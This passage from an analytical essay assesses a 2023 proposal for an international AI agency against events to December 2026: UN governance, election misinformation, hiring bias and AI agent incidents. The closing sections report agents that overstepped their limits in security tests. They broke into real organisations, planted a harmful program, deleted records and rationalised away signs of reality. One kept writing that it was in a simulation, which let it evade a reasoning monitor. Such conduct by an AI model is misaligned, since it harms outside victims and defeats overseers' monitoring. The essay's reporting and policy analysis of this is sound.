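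The scientific panel controls nothing, but the United States opposed it too. The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. American opposition did not prevent the UN from creating an advisory body, but it would matter much more to an agency that needed access to American laboratories.

Trump repeated the rejection at the UN in September 2026. The same month, he hosted technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) reported that Guterres had warned about the dangers of AI shortly after Trump played them down. The main sign of a softer American position was a discussion with China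 about notifying each other of serious AI incidents. Two governments can do that without an international agency, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they set up a hotline in 1963.

China has supported a central role for the UN while promoting an organisation of its own. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. China presented it as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries and coordinate rules. When Guey, Bougault and their co-authors compared international AI bodies in 2026, they still treated the organisation as a proposal and found that it had little institutional structure.

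The Chinese plan could appeal to governments that feel shut out of the American industry. It is less likely to satisfy anyone who wants a neutral inspector, because China, the host, is one of the two countries with the most AI development to inspect. An American-led forum like the one Altman proposed has the same problem. This makes Marcus and Reuel's insistence on neutrality look more sensible, though they never explained how to get Washington and Beijing to accept it.

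France has suggested a way to pressure companies without using either power. President Emmanuel Macron told a summit in Barbados in November 2026 that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that companies should have to agree to its principles before selling in a market. This requirement resembles the market pressure behind ICAO's standards. It would work best if the whole European Union adopted it, since few companies would give up such a large market. But companies can easily agree to principles, so someone would also have to check whether they kept to them.

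### The agency idea returns in 2026

As the Geneva dialogue opened, Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, and Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, called in an article for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Both had been involved in the Advisory Body, so their article is the clearest sign of a change of mind since 2024. They thought events had strengthened the case, citing AI agents, new hacking abilities, job disruption, and a growing gap between the countries that shape AI and those that are only affected by it.

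Their agency would keep a global evidence base and support common standards for testing models, reporting incidents and monitoring. It would help governments learn to regulate, and give them a trusted place to share information about the most serious risks. It would not license every model. It would build on the work of the existing network of institutes, so it would not have to invent its own tests.

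Chesterman and Hall do not mention Marcus and Reuel, but their proposal is more like the IAAI than any other made in 2026. Its biggest improvement on the IAAI is how it would start. Marcus and Reuel thought the agency needed support from both governments and companies, while Chesterman and Hall would begin with willing states, scientists and responsible companies. They name Britain, France, India, Japan and the Gulf states among the possible founders. They accept that the United States and China will be indispensable in the long run, but don't want either to delay the start.

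That would be enough for training officials and agreeing on tests. The forum for sharing information about serious risks would be harder, because much of that information belongs to American companies whose government rejects global governance. Chesterman and Hall argue that the main conflict is between the public and private companies, and that people exaggerate the one between East and West. Every government does have trouble overseeing private developers, but a government that sees its companies as an advantage over a rival has a reason not to restrain them, so the two conflicts are hard to separate. Grossi, the head of the IAEA, also expressed doubts about global oversight the same month.

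In mid-September, Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat, said the world should regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. Tonga had nominated her for UN Secretary-General, and she was one of eight candidates. She warned that a third world war would involve both AI and nuclear weapons, and wanted Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to cooperate on AI, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). She described herself as a very good friend of Trump, which might have helped her raise the subject with him. She did not propose an agency in that interview.

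The next day, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), added infectious diseases to nuclear weapons as an example of a global risk that countries had learned to govern. The OPCW might in some ways be a better model for AI than the IAEA. Its inspectors regularly visit commercial factories that make ordinary products, and its treaty bans chemical weapons for all members, including the United States and China, whereas nuclear law lets five countries keep the bomb. But OPCW inspectors look for particular chemicals, and an AI inspector would have nothing as definite to look for.

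That month, 135 leaders raised AI at the UN General Assembly, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The debate did not produce an agency, but Guterres made one more attempt before leaving office at the end of the year.

On 23 November, at a summit he hosted with Barbados in Bridgetown, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight". It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. Countries would also get help putting these into practice. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries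 could learn from one another, as has long been the practice in aviation.

The day after the summit, Guterres repeated the request to the Security Council and said that the companies building these systems must be accountable, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. He had asked for an agency in 2023 but no longer did, and he did not say who would carry out the oversight. The safety institutes could do some of it, but an American government office would then do part of the independent evaluation of American models, and other countries might doubt its independence.

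A year is also very little time. The General Assembly needed eleven months just to settle the terms of an advisory panel. The summit was more cautious, asking governments only to "begin discussions" on the framework. Guterres will not be in office to press them, and in late November they had yet to choose his successor. The Express Tribune, carrying a report by the news agency AFP, called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China competed for the lead.

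At the Bridgetown summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted governments to be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and to make this "a condition of the sale". She also agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. A small country can put such terms in its own contracts without waiting for a treaty. But Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so it would have as little leverage as Fiji if a company refused those terms.

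### Who does the agency's work now?

By December 2026, governments and international organisations had taken on parts of most of the tasks that Marcus and Reuel gave the IAAI.

| Task in the 2023 proposal | What exists in December 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bring governments, companies, universities and the public together | Global Dialogue, AI summits | Power to decide anything |
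| Advise on policy | UN scientific panel, national institutes, UNESCO's policy tools | A place to take an urgent question |
| Build tools to audit chatbots for bias | Institutes' testing methods, occasional studies | A regular public test that governments share |
| Measure misinformation | General warnings from the UN panel | Regular figures, and access to companies' data |
| Give swift guidance on AI agents | Testing by national institutes | Advice that reaches countries without an institute |
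| Fund research that companies neglect | National and European programmes | A global budget |
| Stay neutral between countries and companies | UN panel members serve as individuals | Independent access to models |

The UN has done best at the first task, bringing more governments into the discussion than Marcus and Reuel could reasonably have expected in 2023. Companies and researchers also attend, but governments run the process. The public's "seat at the table" still depends mostly on which charities and campaign groups can afford to send someone.

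Testing has made good progress, but on a different set of problems. The institutes grew out of a summit on the most advanced AI, so they mostly look for severe dangers, such as help with weapons or hacking, and pay less attention to problems like the biased hiring chatbot. UNESCO published a study of bias in language models in 2024 and found that one of them described women in domestic roles four times as often as men. That is useful evidence, but a single study goes out of date when companies replace their models, and Marcus and Reuel wanted tools that someone could keep using.

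The panel has warned about misinformation but has not provided the measurements Marcus and Reuel had in mind. Guterres summed up the warning in Geneva, saying that a "machine-enabled lie can now persuade as effectively as the truth". Producing regular figures would take data from social media companies, and no UN body can require them to share it.

Some governments can get advice on new AI systems faster than others. When a new kind of agent appears, the British government can ask its own institute to examine it. A government without an institute can wait for the panel's next brief, ask a friendlier or richer country, or rely on the developer. Chesterman and Hall's agency would help most here, and the training network may eventually help too.

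No international body can make companies prove their systems are safe before release. Marcus came to want that power mainly for national regulators.

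## Did the problems it named turn out to need a global body?

Marcus and Reuel based their case on misinformation, biased hiring and AI agents. By December 2026, agents had become the best argument for an international body, because models under test in one country had broken into real organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. Misinformation also crosses borders, but AI seems to have affected the 2024 elections much less than Marcus and Reuel feared. National law can deal with most of the hiring problem.

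### AI in the 2024 elections

The article reported that many AI experts feared a "tsunami of misinformation", which posed "an imminent threat" to the 2024 American presidential election. They also feared for democracy, because people might stop trusting anything they saw.

AI fakes did appear in the 2024 elections. *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland, drew on media reports from the 50 countries that held competitive national elections that year. It recorded 215 incidents, with at least one in 80% of the countries. Candidates and parties produced a quarter of them and foreign actors a fifth, while almost half had no known source. The media reports portrayed 69% as harmful, but IPIE acknowledged that the effect on any particular election was hard to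 measure. The count also depends on what journalists noticed, so it probably misses fakes shared only in private messages.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined 78 cases from a database kept by *WIRED* magazine. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they reported that 39 of the cases involved no intent to deceive. One Californian candidate with laryngitis, for instance, openly used a copy of his own voice to talk to voters. They estimated that making each deceptive fake without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cited a count by the News Literacy Project, in which "cheap fakes" made without AI were seven times as common in the US election as AI-generated content. This is good evidence that deceivers did not need AI, but weaker evidence about the scale of AI deception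 because, as Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out, the database may have missed many cases.

AI content looks much more common if one counts every post. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, ran detection software on 24.7 million posts about the election from July to September 2024. The software judged about 12% of the images and 1.4% of the texts to be AI-generated. These figures cover all AI content, misleading or not, so they would include an obvious AI-generated cartoon of a candidate riding a lion but leave out a genuine photograph with a false caption.

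None of these studies shows whether anyone changed their vote. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the research, argues that people overestimated AI's influence on elections, and lists Marcus among those who had predicted more misinformation. To have any effect, a false story must reach people who already see more political messages than they can absorb, and then persuade them. The review cites an experiment in which about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect. If that much professional advertising hardly moved anyone, AI fakes probably did not decide the election.

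The fear of general distrust is harder to test, because a politician can now dismiss a genuine recording as fake, and a count of fakes would miss that. *Brave New Ballot*, from IFES, a non-profit that supports elections around the world, argues that the evidence from 2024 is no reason to be less vigilant, partly because synthetic content is now so widespread.

The American midterms of November 2026 give some support to both sides. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated advertisements worth over $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Yet Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the advertisements did not sway voters. James Talarico, one of the candidates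 most targeted by deepfakes, won his Senate race in Texas. The warnings of 2023 would hardly have led people to expect his victory, though it proves little, since he might have won by more without the deepfakes.

### How much misinformation does AI produce?

Nobody can yet say how much misinformation there is in total. Researchers do have partial answers on AI's share, and it is rising.

The closest thing to the tool Marcus and Reuel described uses Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to misleading posts. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) sorted more than 150,000 posts with notes about images or videos written up to January 2026. AI had generated 16.3% of the misleading images and 12.8% of the misleading videos. Most of the rest were genuine pictures with misleading captions. The number of AI fakes grew over time, often jumping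 after the release of a new image or video generator. AI images were about one and a half times as common among the most popular 1% of posts as among the misleading images overall.

Chrysidis and colleagues designed their system to take in new notes as X publishes them, so they could produce regular figures. But the figures would cover only one platform, and only the posts its users had chosen to correct. X could also stop publishing the data.

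Fact checkers have seen a similar rise. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British charity Full Fact confirmed or suspected AI in 24% of the fact checks it published between January 2025 and March 2026. A year earlier the share would have been 8%. Fact checkers pick claims that seem worth checking, so some of the increase may reflect their interest in AI. Of the 112 AI-related cases, 66 had little or no potential to cause specific harm, including an image of a soldier with three hands.

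Automatic detection would allow much larger counts, but the detectors are still unreliable. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) examined websites, emails and X posts from 12,977 candidates for American office between 2023 and 2025. Their software flagged 7.6% of the texts and 6.1% of the images as AI-generated. They had tested the image detector on 340 images, half of which an earlier study had identified as AI-generated, and it wrongly flagged about 18 of the other 170. That error rate, roughly one in ten, is higher than the 6.1% of campaign images flagged, so mistakes could account for much of that figure.

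### Who dealt with election fakes?

By 2025, 26 American states had passed laws that banned deceptive AI content in elections or required a label on it. Gueorguieva and colleagues found no overall difference in how much AI content candidates used with or without such a law, though federal candidates used slightly less under one. None of the 505 X posts they checked with apparent AI images carried a label. The missing labels do not show that the candidates broke the law, because most of the laws cover only deceptive material in the last few months before a vote.

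Older rules on automated calls worked better. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters received a recorded call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million under those rules, which apply whether or not the caller uses AI.

Foreign campaigns are the hardest for one country to handle. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to place almost 100 fabricated news stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in outlets around the world (Ahmed 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). OpenAI could see the whole operation because it ran through ChatGPT, but would have seen nothing if the operatives had used a model on their own computers.

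A global agency might have warned all the countries involved, but it could not have punished the operatives unless Iran cooperated. It would have been more useful for the measurements, though even these do not need a treaty. IPIE covered 50 countries without one, but it relied on media reports rather than the social media companies' own data.

### When a chatbot judges a candidate

Chatbots have turned out to be biased in hiring, though often in the opposite direction from what people feared. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 widely used models matched résumés under names that suggested a Black or a White applicant, in 24,024 paired tests for each model. Only one model favoured the White names, and it also favoured men. Models that favoured Black names tended to favour women too. The direction of the bias reversed between older and newer models, so finding no bias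 in last year's model gives little assurance to someone applying for a job this year.

The wording of the job advertisement also affects which candidates a model favours. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested models that anyone can download. They favoured non-White candidates over White ones when the advertisement used inclusive wording, but put non-White candidates at a disadvantage when it used wording about fitting the company's culture. An employer could therefore get a different shortlist from the same applicants by rewriting a paragraph of the advertisement.

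*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that the way researchers set up an audit can matter as much as the bias they are trying to measure. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree about the same chatbot, and a regulator would have to choose a method before it could enforce anything. This supports Marcus and Reuel's call for auditing tools but makes the tools harder to design.

According to *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), about one organisation in four uses automation or AI in hiring. Ordinary discrimination law applies to employers whatever software they use, and some places have added their own rules.

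New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit every year for tools that largely make or replace hiring decisions. Employers must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If a tool picks 54% of men and 46% of women, the result for women is 0.85. The law sets no minimum, but a rejected candidate's lawyer can read the published result. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), by researchers at a hiring-software company, cites one of these audits.

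The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, but the duties for such systems had not taken effect by December 2026. American courts have moved faster in one case. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools had rejected him because of his race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge let the case go ahead on the argument that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. If Mobley wins, people will be able to hold both the employer and the supplier of a hiring tool responsible.

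These rules do little about the manager in the Economist article, who consults ChatGPT privately. Neither a national regulator nor a global agency would know it had happened.

The best argument for international work on hiring is that employers in many countries use the same few models. Gao and colleagues tested names that signal race in the United States. An Indian regulator might care more about caste, and a Kenyan one about ethnic group. A shared method that used local names would save each regulator from developing its own. But the employer, the job and the candidate are usually in the same country, so a national court can settle the dispute once somebody has the evidence.

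### From AutoGPT to real break-ins

AutoGPT was the least impressive of the article's examples in 2023, a clumsy program for enthusiasts, and people worried mostly about what might come next. In the article, Marek Rosa worried partly that "we don't know what they are talking about". In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

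The break-ins during security tests were more serious. Developers test how well a model can hack by giving it a practice target and switching off some of the model's usual safeguards. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

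Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations. The company found a fourth in August. In all four, the model had been told that it had no internet access, but an error in the test setup had left a connection open.

In the worst incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 put a harmful program in a public software library used by programmers worldwide. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then entered a real security company's database. Another model attacked a real business that shared a name with its fictional target and deleted some of the business's records.

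Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, but changed its mind in September after a longer investigation. It concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When its staff recreated part of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The staff found no sign that the models had coordinated with other agents, hidden what they did or pursued goals of their own.

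These incidents involved leading companies and single models, whereas Marcus and Reuel worried about amateurs linking several unreliable systems together. But the article was right that agents would need close attention, and right about the kind of defence. Anthropic tested several monitors, which are roughly the "antivirus" that Rosa had suggested, on records of the three original incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation.

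### Who investigated the agents?

The companies mostly investigated themselves. Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR, an independent American evaluator, for an investigation of at least eight weeks. METR would see the records and could interview staff, who would be free to share confidential information. METR got this access only because Anthropic agreed to it.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its own tests. The institute's staff had deliberately given the model internet access for the test (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). The institute published its own investigation in October. It deserves credit for disclosing the incident, but a public inspector that runs dangerous tests also needs somebody to check its work.

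The European Commission was the most active regulator:

- By 31 July it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, as reported by Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It was also adding 38 people to its AI Office to monitor AI companies, according to Fortune (2026).
- In August it sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the AI Act (Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).
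- In September it confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the German wiki. It would not say when the report had arrived, although the Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay.

By early December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either company. But it acts for 27 countries, so it has more leverage over American companies than Germany would have had alone. No global body appears to have taken part in any of the investigations.

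A gap remains for countries outside the EU, which may have to rely on a foreign AI company or its government for records of an attack. If one of the 15 systems that installed the harmful program had belonged to a hospital in Kenya, Kenyan police could have examined the hospital's computers, but the records that explained the attack would have been in the United States with Anthropic. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected by its incidents, but another company might not have, and Kenya would then have had to ask the American authorities for help.

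Under ICAO's rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built and registered the aircraft can send representatives. Kenya can therefore investigate the crash of an American-built airliner and expect American help, but it has no such arrangement for incidents involving an American-built AI model.

The opposing view is that the United States could have prevented most of this with its own law. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated from the internet. A federal law requiring isolation and prompt reporting would have covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which also had an incident, without negotiation with other countries. Police forces also have long experience of working together on hacking, which they could apply when an AI does it.

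This is a strong argument about prevention, at least while most of the leading developers are American. It is weaker on helping victims, because a national law need not give a foreign hospital the right to a warning and would not bind a developer in another country. Governments could fill that gap with a fairly short agreement to warn one another and share records after an incident. Marcus and Reuel's agency could have given good advice on how to isolate a test, but it would have had no right to those records.
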